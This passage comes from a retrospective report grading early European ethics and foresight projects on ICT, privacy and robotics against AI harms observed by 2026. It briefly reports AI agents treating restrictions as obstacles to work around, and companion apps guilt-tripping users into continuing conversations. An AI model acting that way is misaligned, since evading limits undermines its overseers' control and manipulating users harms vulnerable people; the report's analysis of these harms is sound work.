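The first of these is a mechanism match for surveillance, though not for mistaken identification. The third came close to a real case. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government charge that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers for years. Brey had written that hidden devices would collect data and that children could not consent, but he did not connect the two points.

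Brey took products from other people's forecasts, including fridges that do their own shopping, interactive bathroom mirrors, and stereos that choose music to suit the mood of the room. Streaming services now do something like the last of these. Few people let their fridge do the shopping, but AI agents can buy things for their users. The fridge example came close to raising a useful question, but Brey did not ask what would happen if the fridge bought something its owner had not wanted.

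One worked example is not a horizon scan, and Brey admitted that even a thorough forecast would "necessarily overlook" many likely products and uses.

### Wright's questions for developers

In *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology* (2010), David Wright of the London consultancy Trilateral Research proposed that developers answer a set of questions with the people a product would affect before launching it. He grouped the questions under the four principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and added a section on privacy. He preferred questions to rules because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

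His first example was Google Buzz, a social network launched in February 2010 that automatically built each Gmail user's network from the people they emailed, without asking whether they wanted one. Such a list can reveal someone's doctor, lover or confidential source. Google had to change the service within days, which Wright thought an assessment might have avoided. Buzz was a case of function creep, so the example counts as a mechanism match for personal data, although Wright was describing something that had already happened.

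He also raised the good question of whether the British government should create electronic health records for everyone who did not refuse, on the basis of "implied consent". In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that a London hospital had broken the law when it gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test an app. The hospital had relied on implied consent.

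The main weakness of Wright's approach, as Brey saw, is that it doesn't explain how developers and the people they consult can know what will happen. Brey thought it better suited to a particular project with a known design than to a technology still in the laboratory. That is probably right, but several of the twelve harms did come from particular projects. The Dutch tax office knew in 2013 what its risk system would be for and that nationality was one of its inputs. It could have answered a question about discrimination before the launch without forecasting anything.

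### Nordmann's objection

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused ethicists of quietly treating possibilities as facts. Their sentences begin with a possibility, such as "if machines could read people's thoughts", and end with a consequence that seems to need attention now, such as new privacy rules for brains.

He had three complaints about work on nanotechnology and human enhancement. First, the forecasts are often credulous, as when someone extends a short trend far into the future. Second, ethical concern is scarce, so the more ethicists devote to an implausible future, the less they have for the present. Third, people cannot sensibly judge a world whose inhabitants will differ from them. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, gave an example of the second complaint. Ethicists were discussing devices that read thoughts while mostly ignoring deep-brain stimulation, which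 was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even personalities.

Nordmann's later discussion paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, turned to techno-moral scenarios. He agreed with their inventors that people's values change along with technology, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that we are being paternalistic when we judge future people's world by our own values. He was happy for people to imagine different worlds and ask whether they would like them, as long as nobody presented these worlds as the coming future. He also thought that focusing too much on the future makes people overlook what already exists. His example was fracking, an old idea that surprised experts who expected the latest science to decide where energy would come from.

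Defenders of speculation replied that some possibilities would be disruptive enough to deserve thought even if remote, and that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the other questions ethicists could have studied in the same time. The American scholar David Guston, whom Nordmann quotes, feared that an "ethical ostrich" who attends only to the present may help to perpetuate present injustices. Grunwald, who directs the institute that led ETICA's evaluation, accepted speculation if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it is, but he would call it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

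Nordmann's record on his own examples is mixed. He was right about the proposal to rewrite criminal law so that it could hold machines responsible, since courts still hold people and companies responsible for what machines do.

Nordmann was less right about brain implants. He mocked the draft minutes of a workshop, which reported that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. The minutes suggested that, at that rate of improvement, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but it was closer than Nordmann's tone suggested. He had insisted that controlling a device is not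 the same as transmitting thoughts, and that distinction mostly holds, because these implants pick up signals for moving the mouth. In 2025, however, researchers also decoded some silently imagined words and tested a mental password to keep the device from picking up private ones.

Nordmann did worst on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2006 that nobody could rule out human-level machine intelligence by 2050, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann replied that this was no reason to discuss the consequences of "something that remains incredible". His reply was logically sound, because being unable to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen, but it was poor advice about where to direct attention. Only twenty years later, AI proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

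The objection is stronger against the summer school's false alarms. Mind-reading lie detectors, torture by brain implant, immortality through bioelectronics and a population living unknowingly in a virtual world all depended on breakthroughs that nobody had made, and none had appeared on any notable scale by the end of 2026. Most of the false alarms involved brain and body technologies, as in ETICA's desk analysis. If the participants had followed Nordmann, they would have spent that time on email providers and automated decisions, where they had something useful to contribute.

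But they would probably also have left out the obsequious robots. In 2010 a machine that learned to flatter its owner was about as speculative as one that detected lies in the brain, and the participants had no obvious way to tell which was coming. Nordmann's rule removes many false alarms but also some of the best warnings. Grunwald's condition, that authors say how speculative each idea is, loses fewer of those warnings.

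### Did it help to start from concrete uses?

The table shows grades for the summer school, Brey's worked examples and Wright's opening examples. "Heading only" means that a harm fits only a heading on Brey's checklist. Wright was offering questions to developers rather than predictions, so "None" in his column does not count as a miss.

| Harm | Summer school | Brey | Wright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated decisions | Mechanism; discrimination not raised | Heading only | None |
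| 2. Face recognition | Theme | Mechanism for surveillance; mistaken identification not raised | Theme |
| 3. Automated driving | Theme | Heading only | None |
| 4. Recommendation systems | Mechanism | Heading only | None |
| 5. Fabricated images | Theme | Heading only | None |
| 6. Fraud and cyberattack | Theme | Heading only | None |
| 7. False statements | Miss | Heading only | None |
| 8. Chatbots | Mechanism | Theme | None |
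| 9. Work and data | Mechanism for personal data; theme for creative work | Theme | Mechanism for personal data |
| 10. Workers | Miss | Heading only | None |
| 11. Energy and water | Theme | Heading only | None |
| 12. AI agents | Theme | Theme | None |

The summer school's discussions match the themes only weakly. On fabricated images, for example, the participants discussed only sexual offences against avatars. On AI agents, they asked how much control people would have over military robots and what would happen when a robot that learns goes wrong.

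Starting from concrete uses did not produce more mechanism matches. The workshop participants had four, or three if a strict grader rejects the one on automated decisions, while ETICA's experts had five on the same eight technologies. The participants also had no case matches. Their mechanism matches were more specific than the experts', though, because they named a kind of company and its motive. The participants had only a workshop to produce them, while the experts had a two-year project.

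The two groups also missed different harms. The experts found job losses and energy use in the literature. The participants missed both, because people who picture a product in use think of the customer and perhaps the company, but not of displaced workers or power stations. The participants did foresee decisions being made cheaply and never checked, which ETICA's published summaries mention only as a matter of legal rights. Together the two groups described the mechanism of six of the twelve harms, more than either did alone.

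Stahl and Flick, however, valued the workshop mainly because its answers overlapped with ETICA's analysis. They concluded that the analysis was compatible with what "educated lay people" would see, and called the exercise a success. The answers that did not overlap would have been more useful to ETICA, because they raised points its experts had left out.

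## Forecasts from privacy case studies and expert surveys

ETICA's researchers and the summer school participants seldom dated their warnings. The PRACTIS team asked experts to give dates and to score how much each technology threatened privacy, so anyone can now check some of the answers. PRESCIENT's researchers wrote long case studies of a few technologies and collected no such figures. The Commission had asked both teams about privacy, and this affected the remedies they proposed even more than the harms they found.

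### The PRACTIS survey

The PRACTIS partners came from Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Israel and Poland. They searched five fields (nanotechnology, medicine and biometrics, robotics, cognition, and ICT) and described 79 technologies that might affect privacy. They then asked experts around the world about 39 of these in an online survey. The experts estimated when each technology would be widely used and rated its threat to privacy from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). According to CORDIS, 266 people answered at least some of the questions, so some scores probably come from far fewer people.

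| Technology | Expected in widespread use | Threat score | Situation at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-to-brain communication | 2028 | 4.73 | Not yet due; laboratory experiments only |
| Surveillance by robots and "cyborg insects" | 2023 | 4.64 | Police drones are common; insects carrying sensors are not |
| Face recognition | 2012 | 4.47 | On Facebook by 2011; common on phones and in policing some years later |
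| Mobile phone tracking | 2012 | 4.33 | Correct |
| Mind-reading gadgets | 2023 | 4.31 | Shops sell headsets that measure brain signals, but these cannot read thoughts |
| Reality mining (inferring habits from phone data) | 2018 | 4.08 | Correct |
| Portable genome sequencing | 2023 | 3.89 | Pocket-sized devices exist, mainly for laboratories |
| Advanced AI | 2023 | 2.94 | Correct; ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |
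| AI-based conversation | 2016 to 2020 | 2.91 | Correct for voice assistants; about two years early for open-ended conversation |

The experts' dates were most accurate for technologies people could already buy. Their date for phone tracking, for example, was 2012, which was hardly a forecast. They expected nine technologies to spread between 2021 and 2025, but several of these, such as surveillance by nanotechnology, are still far from common. Advanced AI was in the same group, and its date of 2023 turned out to be very good. But the term could cover many kinds of machine, so the experts deserve only part of the credit.

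The threat scores look worse in hindsight. In a published ranking of 29 technologies, advanced AI came 24th and AI-based conversation 25th, just below invisibility cloaks. The experts did expect advanced AI to make people more sensitive about their privacy, scoring it 4.07 on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant more sensitive.

AI scored low partly because the experts were scoring threats to privacy. An expert who feared that talking machines would mislead people, or encourage someone to self-harm, could not express this in a privacy score. But the experts also underestimated AI's threat to privacy. People now tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their suicidal thoughts. The experts gave some of their highest scores to devices that would take information from people who wanted to hide it, and apparently thought less about a machine that people would choose to confide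 in.

The team chose to look beyond ICT, which it called the "usual suspect", so it filled the survey with brain and body technologies. These were also the main source of false alarms in ETICA's work and at the summer school.

### What the teenagers said

PRACTIS also surveyed 1,428 high-school pupils in the six countries and, for comparison, 125 adults. The pupils said privacy was fairly important to them but reported behaviour that put it at risk. The researchers thought this was less contradictory than it looked. Teenagers regarded social networks as part of their private lives, tried to control who saw what, and would give up some privacy for discounts or convenience. Adults were more aware of privacy and used social networks less, but they would also give up some privacy, especially for security. Israeli pupils were more willing than Austrian and German ones to let the state monitor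 internet traffic.

The researchers concluded that teenagers' idea of privacy was becoming more flexible rather than disappearing. That seems to fit people who keep their photographs from their parents but tell a chatbot their secrets. But in the policy recommendations, the team cited the same survey as evidence of "a clear and risky trend" among adolescents to disregard privacy. The survey was exploratory and the adult group was small, so the first, more cautious conclusion is better.

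The PRACTIS team also saw that users could harm one another, and complained that the law hardly dealt with people who publish their friends' photographs and stories without permission. The schoolboys in Almendralejo did worse, using AI to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. This is only a theme match, because PRACTIS did not suggest that software would fabricate the pictures.

### Privacy and data protection in PRESCIENT

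One of PRESCIENT's four partners was Trilateral Research, the firm of David Wright, who had proposed the questions for developers. The team's first report, *PRESCIENT. Privacy and emerging fields of science and technology* (Gutwirth, Gellert and colleagues, 2011), dealt with the meaning of privacy and data protection, which people often treat as the same thing.

The researchers called the legal right to privacy an "opacity tool" because it keeps the state and companies out of parts of a person's life. Data protection is a "transparency tool", which normally allows an organisation to use personal data but sets conditions, such as telling people what the data are for. It also serves other purposes, including protection against discrimination. Encrypting the images from an airport body scanner can protect a passenger's data, but the scanner still intrudes on their privacy by examining what is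 under their clothes.

Finn, Friedewald and colleagues (2011), in *Privacy, data protection and ethical issues in new and emerging technologies*, then studied five groups of technologies:

- travel cards and passports with radio-frequency chips
- body scanners and drones
- "second-generation" biometrics, which recognise or classify people by traits such as their walk or voice, often from a distance
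- the sequencing of a person's whole DNA
- human enhancement, meaning brain-computer interfaces and drugs such as Ritalin

For the part on citizens, the team reviewed existing opinion surveys and focus groups. In the surveys, 63% of people said disclosing personal information was a big issue for them, yet many accepted it as part of modern life. According to CORDIS, people worried about identity fraud and about organisations using data for new purposes, but had little idea where their data went after the first organisation collected them. The team asked Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and Wikimedia how many people requested their own data, but either could not reach anyone responsible or got no usable answer. Nineteen data protection authorities replied to a questionnaire and reported more complaints and too little money.

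### Biometrics and the reuse of data

Finn and colleagues foresaw that machines would recognise people covertly and from a distance. They discussed Facebook's new tool for suggesting who was in a photograph, which was on by default. Hamburg's data protection authority said Facebook was building the world's largest biometric database, from an estimated 75 billion photographs and 450 million tagged people. Facebook rejected the claim.

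They also reported an "other-race effect" in face recognition software, whose accuracy with different races depended on where it was built. In their final report, the PRESCIENT researchers expected biometrics to work less well for some racial groups, which might therefore find it harder to use state services.

Police were starting to compare DNA from crime scenes with everyone in a database instead of with chosen suspects. In their chapters on DNA, Finn and colleagues warned that the more profiles the police compared, the more errors there would be, and that these could lead to wrongful accusations and miscarriages of justice. The Detroit police made the same kind of error using facial recognition when they arrested Robert Williams, who is Black.

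PRESCIENT therefore gets a case match for face recognition, the first for any of these exercises. Its researchers described covert recognition and false matches, named the police, and identified the racial groups for whom the software worked badly. A strict grader would allow only a mechanism match, because the researchers made these points in separate chapters and did not combine them.

Finn and colleagues applied the idea of function creep, the reuse of data for new purposes, to biometric databases, as ETICA's researchers had done for the cloud. Their example was Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, which the police also gained access to. They thought the temptation to reuse data would be greater with second-generation biometrics, because a recording of someone's walk or voice may also reveal an illness or a mood. This is a mechanism match for personal data taken for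 new purposes.

### Profiling as unfair treatment

Although both projects approached the subject in terms of privacy, their wording mostly shows concern about how organisations treat people based on their data, as well as about who holds it. Finn and colleagues defined profiling as applying a profile to someone, "particularly in order to take automatic decisions concerning him or her". They wrote that the operators of travel-card systems could "categorise individuals and/or discriminate against them", and called this a problem of equality. They also feared that organisations would mine biometric databases to target "specific ethnic minorities or other vulnerable groups".

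That is close to what the Dutch tax office did when it used nationality as a risk factor. Only the mechanism matches, because the researchers were thinking of bodies and travel cards and did not mention benefit claims.

Participants in PRACTIS's focus groups said that data on health, religion, opinions and sexuality "should not be used to classify or discriminate people". The team added that people would face decisions, based on their profiles, that they could neither understand nor contest. It found that people who depended on others for money or care had little or no privacy. Together, these points describe the Dutch parents' situation quite well, since they had to give the state their details to get the benefit and then struggled to challenge its accusations. But the team did not connect these points, so PRACTIS also counts as a mechanism match.

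The privacy frame had more effect on the remedies. The PRACTIS team recommended more control over one's data, better consent, privacy labels on products and a privacy officer in every organisation. Consent does little to protect a parent who must fill in a form to get childcare benefit. The team also noted that some future technologies would act on data immediately without storing them. It conceded that these technologies might affect people's liberty, but wrote that "from the data protection perspective, taken on its own, they are an improvement". An automatic gate that deletes its recordings would protect a man's data, but it could still refuse to let him in because of the way he walks.

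The focus groups also raised attention as a concern closely related to privacy, and the PRACTIS team agreed that companies increasingly competed to capture and manipulate it. The team saw profiling as a way to save people's attention, but warned that such systems could also leave them disoriented. This describes the business behind recommendation systems, so it is a mechanism match, although nobody mentioned harmful content. The team said attention should be a major political concern, but none of its 24 detailed recommendations deals with the capture of attention. The closest is a legal right to be unreachable for a while.

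PRESCIENT's researchers knew that critics said privacy assessments neglected other ethical issues. They responded with a combined privacy and ethical assessment in 16 steps, which Venier, Mordini and colleagues (2013) presented in *A privacy and ethical impact assessment framework for emerging sciences and technologies*. Such an assessment could have prompted questions about unfair treatment even where an organisation had every right to hold the data.

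### Personal data as training material

Neither team foresaw that companies would gather personal data to train general models. Both were concerned with what an organisation might learn about a particular person and then do to them. A company that trains a model uses the words and pictures of millions of people as examples, and usually doesn't care who they are.

Finn and colleagues discussed Facebook's photographs as a database for identifying the people in them. Facebook also used photographs from the site to train a face-matching system, which its researchers reported in 2014. They trained it on about four million pictures of faces, which users had unknowingly labelled for this purpose when they tagged their friends.

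The best parallel with AI in either project again comes from the work on DNA. Scientists pool samples from many donors in "biobanks" to find general patterns. Finn and colleagues pointed out that donors cannot give proper consent if nobody yet knows what their samples may reveal. Someone who posted a photograph in 2011 could not have consented to its use in an image generator either. But the researchers applied the point only to genetics, and their main fear was that someone would identify an anonymous donor.

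### The twelve harms

The grades below cover the two projects' final reports on CORDIS and, for PRESCIENT, the biometrics and concluding chapters of the case-study report.

| Harm | PRACTIS | PRESCIENT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated decisions | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| 2. Face recognition | Mechanism for surveillance; mistaken identification not found | Case |
| 3. Automated driving | Not found | Theme |
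| 4. Recommendation systems | Mechanism | Theme |
| 5. Fabricated images | Theme | Theme |
| 6. Fraud and cyberattack | Theme | Theme |
| 7. False statements | Not found | Theme |
| 8. Chatbots | Not found | Not found |
| 9. Work and data | Mechanism for personal data; creative work not found | Mechanism for personal data; creative work not found |
| 10. Workers | Not found | Not found |
| 11. Energy and water | Not found | Not found |
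| 12. AI agents | Theme | Not found |

PRACTIS has four matches at the level of mechanism and PRESCIENT has three, counting the case match. All concern harms that begin when an organisation collects information about people. The agreement between the teams is weak evidence because they knew each other's work. The book of abstracts for PRESCIENT's final conference, held in Berlin in November 2012, lists Brey and Stahl as speakers and PRACTIS's coordinator as a session chair (*Privacy, data protection and ethical issues in new and emerging technologies*, 2012).

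Outside privacy, the matches are weak. PRESCIENT's theme match for automated driving comes from a remark about drones killing people in war. Its match for false statements is more interesting, because Finn and colleagues worried that people who bought genetic tests directly from companies would receive wrong information, without a doctor to explain it, and make harmful decisions. People who take a chatbot's medical advice run a similar risk. PRACTIS's theme match for AI agents comes from one of its five scenarios, in which machines have gained "a certain supremacy over human beings" and people may be quite content with less work. The scenarios range from no privacy at all to as much as each person wants, so at least one was likely to resemble the present.

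Neither team's task included electricity or car crashes, so it would be unfair to blame them for leaving these out. PRESCIENT's partners had promised an "early identification" of ethical issues in their plan on CORDIS, but later conceded that theirs was "not a genuine foresight project". Emotional dependence on chatbots is a more serious omission, at least for PRACTIS. The team's expert survey included both AI-based conversation and "robots as social actors", but the only harm the team asked about was the loss of privacy.

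## Forecasts from ethics committees and experts in robot law

During the privacy projects, the European Commission also asked its own ethics committee for advice on ICT. Two groups of experts, one British and one funded by the Commission, drafted guidance on robots. They had to decide what a designer should do and who should pay for an accident, so they were often more practical than the ethicists. But most of them pictured machines with bodies, and of the twelve harms, only automated driving comes from a machine that moves.

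### The European Group on Ethics

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies had up to 15 independent members, appointed by the Commission's president. On 21 March 2011 the president, José Manuel Barroso, asked the group for an opinion on ICT. The members first held an open round table to collect data and views from interested parties, according to the European Commission's *Ethical aspects of information and communication technologies* (2012). On 22 February 2012 they adopted Opinion 26, the 88-page *Ethics of information and communication technologies* (2012).

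*Governance of ICT Security* (2014), from the Commission's research service, the JRC, describes Opinion 26 as the group's first analysis of ICT, although the members had already examined electronic implants in 2005. According to the JRC, they dealt with some "key-problems in ICT ethics", particular applications, new fields of research and future developments. This description is too general to show whether they discussed profiling, automated decisions or unequal treatment, so Opinion 26 has no grades in the table below.

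The same group adopted Opinion 28, *Ethics of Security and Surveillance Technologies* (2014), less than a year after Edward Snowden revealed how American and British intelligence services monitored communications. It covered location tracking, surveillance cameras, drones and border control, and questioned the idea that people must trade freedom for security. The rights cited at the start included equality before the law, non-discrimination and the presumption of innocence. These rights are relevant to the cases of the Dutch parents and Robert Williams in Detroit, but listing them counts only as a theme match.

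### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 Britain's research councils for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC) and for the arts and humanities held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the participants had little guidance and didn't have to produce anything. The academics wanted something to show for their time, so everyone spent much of the last day writing a set of rules, which they agreed by consensus. The rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) later published them in a journal, almost unchanged, as *Principles of Robotics*.

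The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because those laws tell robots how to behave, when the people who design, sell and use robots are the ones responsible. Its own five rules are for those people:

1. Don't design robots as weapons, except for national security.
2. Design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. Humans are the responsible agents.
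3. Make robots safe and secure, like other products.
4. Don't use the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users. A robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. Make it possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

The participants also worried about their reputation. They thought the public had stopped listening to scientists who worked on genetically modified crops, and they feared that irresponsible colleagues could cause the same thing to happen to them.

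### Emotional attachment without a body

The fourth rule was the hardest to phrase. Boden and colleagues welcomed robot toys that could comfort people who are unable to keep a pet. But once an owner became attached to the toy, its manufacturer could get the owner or the family to spend more money by claiming that the toy had needs or desires. The group therefore wanted anyone dealing with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really was. Its suggestions included a visible bar code and a public register.

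It is debatable whether this is a mechanism match for emotional dependence and self-harm linked to chatbots. The group described an unfair bill, while the parents who sued chatbot companies allege that their children died. Nobody in the group suggested that a machine might encourage its user to self-harm or lead someone to withdraw from other people. A strict grader could say that the group described how a different harm could come about, and allow only a theme match.

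However, companion apps have since done almost exactly what the group feared. They appear to have feelings, vulnerable people become attached to them, and the companies profit from the attachment. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases the app tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving.

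None of these steps requires a body, and evidence of this existed long before 2010. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed text. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The British group could have extended its rule to software without predicting any new technology.

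The rule should count as a mechanism match for emotional dependence and get no credit for predicting self-harm. It is not a case match, because "vulnerable users" could mean almost anyone and the main example was a toy in place of a pet.

The remedy, a transparency rule, has held up less well than the warning. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Sewell Setzer knew he wasn't talking to a person, and that his chats on Character.AI carried a reminder that everything the characters said was made up. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) called the rule a step in the right direction but thought it needed more detail, because researchers disagree about what counts as deception by a robot. If a user knows the truth and becomes attached anyway, arguably nobody has deceived them, and a transparency rule does little to help.

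### RoboLaw

RoboLaw was a much larger effort. It cost €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). From 2012 its lawyers, engineers and philosophers compared the law in several European countries, the United States, Japan and China. They also consulted insurers, car companies, trade unions, surgeons and "cyborg associations". They released their *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the European Parliament two days later. The project's coordinator also co-wrote a paper for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, *Regulating Robotics* (Bertolini and Palmerini, 2014).

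In the final report on CORDIS, the researchers doubted that one law could suit every robot, so they studied four kinds separately:

- **Automated cars.** The main question was whether the risk of being sued would keep manufacturers from selling them.
- **Surgical robots.** EU law checked the safety of the machine but not the skill of the surgeon using it. The researchers proposed special training, a final exam and a European certificate.
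- **Prostheses.** Ordinary product liability might give manufacturers and users the wrong incentives, so the researchers considered other ways to ensure safety and compensation.
- **Care robots.** Critics feared that these would isolate old and disabled people or make them dependent on devices.

Three of the four are medical or care technologies. The researchers chose them partly because Europe's population was ageing and carers were expected to be scarce. They wanted the law to encourage useful robots as well as restrain dangerous ones.

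### Who pays when an automated car crashes

A robot cannot be liable, so an injured person has to claim against another person or a company. Under fault liability, the claimant must show that someone could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the claimant still has to show what caused the damage. RoboLaw's lawyers expected this to be difficult because an accident might result from a combination of hardware, self-learning software, sensors and unpredictable surroundings, and the owner might have had no real control over the machine.

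Researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands argued that strict product liability gives manufacturers a reason to build safe self-driving cars, but that fear of lawsuits might also delay the cars' introduction, which they called a "chilling effect". They thought insurance could reduce that effect without removing the incentive, and recommended serious consideration of Sweden's first-party system, in which people injured in a car claim from that car's insurer, whoever was at fault. In most EU countries, the victim of a crash claims from the insurer of whoever was liable.

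The problem of proof was real, and lawmakers have since addressed it. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays the victims when a car driving itself causes an accident, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and let a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

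There is less evidence that liability had a chilling effect. Driverless taxis spread early in the United States, where juries can award far more in damages than European courts usually do, so liability cannot have been the decisive obstacle.

RoboLaw gets a mechanism match for automated driving. Its account of how accidents happen fits the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where software responded badly to a situation that a human driver had created. The account was about robots in general and was mainly meant to explain why the cause of an accident would be hard to prove, but a generous grader could call it a case match because the researchers named automated cars. Their final report does not mention drivers who trust the car and stop watching the road, as happened in many of the Autopilot crashes. Boden and colleagues came closer to predicting one legal outcome, because they expected that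 designers and users would sometimes share the fault, as a Miami jury later decided in a case against Tesla.

The Tilburg researchers also concluded that people might sometimes put comfort, freedom, privacy, equality or the pleasure of driving ahead of safety. That is a fair point about whether automated cars should be compulsory, but readers learned little from it about how the cars might kill someone.

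### Why machines with bodies were a poor guide

The grades for RoboLaw are based on its final report on CORDIS, which only summarises the guidelines. The Principles are short enough to grade in full.

| Harm | Principles of Robotics | RoboLaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated decisions | Miss | Theme |
| 2. Face recognition | Theme | Theme |
| 3. Automated driving | Theme | Mechanism |
| 4. Recommendation systems | Miss | Not found |
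| 5. Fabricated images | Theme | Not found |
| 6. Fraud and cyberattack | Theme | Theme |
| 7. False statements | Miss | Not found |
| 8. Chatbots | Mechanism for dependence; self-harm not raised | Theme |
| 9. Work and data | Theme for personal data; creative work not raised | Theme |
| 10. Workers | Miss | Theme; data labelling not found |
| 11. Energy and water | Miss | Theme |
| 12. AI agents | Theme | Theme |

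RoboLaw and the short text that a group wrote at the end of a retreat each had one mechanism match, fewer than any of the earlier exercises except the worked examples of Brey and Wright. That is forgivable for a text of a few pages. It is harder to excuse for RoboLaw, which had more than two years and did most of its work after the Toronto team's success with deep learning in 2012.

The Commission had funded RoboLaw to study robots, and its researchers defined these to include "softbots", meaning autonomous software agents, though none of their four case studies was about software. They considered whether software agents could make contracts, and imagined care robots that would buy food, medicine or bus tickets for their owners. They also pointed out that programmers struggle to turn vague legal standards, such as reasonableness, into code. This difficulty is close to the problem with the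 AI agents of 2026, which sometimes treated a restriction as an obstacle to work around.

A machine with a body brings physical injury to mind, because it can hit someone or cut in the wrong place, and courts, insurers and safety inspectors already know how to deal with injuries. A program that ranks videos, invents a court case or scores a benefit claim causes harm through information, and RoboLaw's legal categories were less likely to bring such harm to mind. Robots also spread slowly because someone has to build and sell each one, whereas ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months.

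The same focus shaped the researchers' questions about creative work. They asked who, if anyone, owns the copyright in something a robot makes. It was a good question, and in March 2025 an American appeals court answered part of it by ruling that copyright requires a human author. But the researchers did not ask whose work the machine would learn from, the question behind Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

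Boden and colleagues almost looked beyond robots' bodies when they discussed open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. They supported it, but asked what would happen if "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who use other people's tools, got hold of robots. If the question were about AI models instead of robots, it would be the current argument over whether developers should let anyone download their most capable systems. It remains a theme match because the group only asked the question.

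### Robot personhood and machine rights

RoboLaw's clearest false alarm was about human enhancement. The researchers saw "strong indications" that more effective enhancement technologies would arrive soon, and devoted a workshop, a conference and a book to the subject. By the end of 2026, robotic limbs were helping disabled people, but hardly anyone used one to exceed normal human ability.

Legal personhood for robots is harder to classify. RoboLaw's lawyers found that no country they studied recognised it. They thought that lawmakers could create it, as they had for companies, but that a robot would need to be registered, own property and have someone to represent it in court. The British group took the firmer position that a robot is a tool and "never legally responsible for anything".

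The idea became more prominent in 2017, when the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most advanced could be responsible for damage they caused. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* describes the accompanying proposals for compulsory insurance and a fund for victims who would otherwise go uncompensated. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposed status in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule it out.

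Robot personhood is so far a false alarm by the definition used for the other forecasts. No country treats an AI system as a legal person, and courts have handled cases involving AI without the idea. This counts little against RoboLaw, because its lawyers described personhood as an option and did not predict that anyone would adopt it.

It may be too early to judge, because the Parliament was speaking of the long run, and fifteen years from the end of RoboLaw is 2029. AI agents now buy things and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so courts may see more cases in which no human could have foreseen what the agent did. That is a good reason to keep the verdict provisional. Even in those cases, though, compulsory insurance could compensate the victims without making the agent a legal person.

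The case for waiting is stronger with machine rights. A company can be a legal person without feeling anything, but a moral claim to rights probably depends on whether a machine can have experiences, and nobody has a reliable test for that. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. If machines could suffer, none of the incident databases would show it, so the lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence here than for brain implants or enhanced limbs.

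## What researchers studying systems already in use saw at the time

None of the European exercises explained how AI agents might exceed their instructions or mentioned the badly paid people who would label the data that AI learns from. Whether they could have done so depends partly on what other researchers had published by 2014. Most of those researchers were studying software that banks, airlines, advertisers and employers already used, not trying to predict anything, but some of the harms of 2026 were visible there on a small scale.

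### Software that discriminates

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined 17 systems from fields such as banking, medicine and law. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. They gave the hypothetical example of a credit program that gave poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames.

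Some of the bias they found came from prejudices that existed before the program, and some came from technical limits. An airline booking screen, for example, could show only a few flights at a time, so the ranking decided which airlines travel agents saw first. Other bias appeared only later, when a program's users changed. The program that matched American medical graduates with hospitals dated from the early 1950s, when few women studied medicine. It put couples at a disadvantage once many graduates were married to each other.

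Friedman and Nissenbaum also explained why a biased program can do more damage than a biased official. The program costs little to copy, its bias may stay hidden in the code, and the person it turns down has nobody to argue with. Their account describes what happened to the Dutch parents better than anything in the European exercises. It is a case match for discriminatory automated decisions because it identifies the people affected, though it concerns credit rather than benefits.

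Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote mainly about rules that people had programmed. *Profiling the European Citizen* (Hildebrandt and Gutwirth, 2008) deals with patterns that software finds for itself. It came out of FIDIS, an EU-funded network of 24 research institutes. Specialists in law, computing and other fields wrote the chapters, and an expert from another discipline replied to nearly every one.

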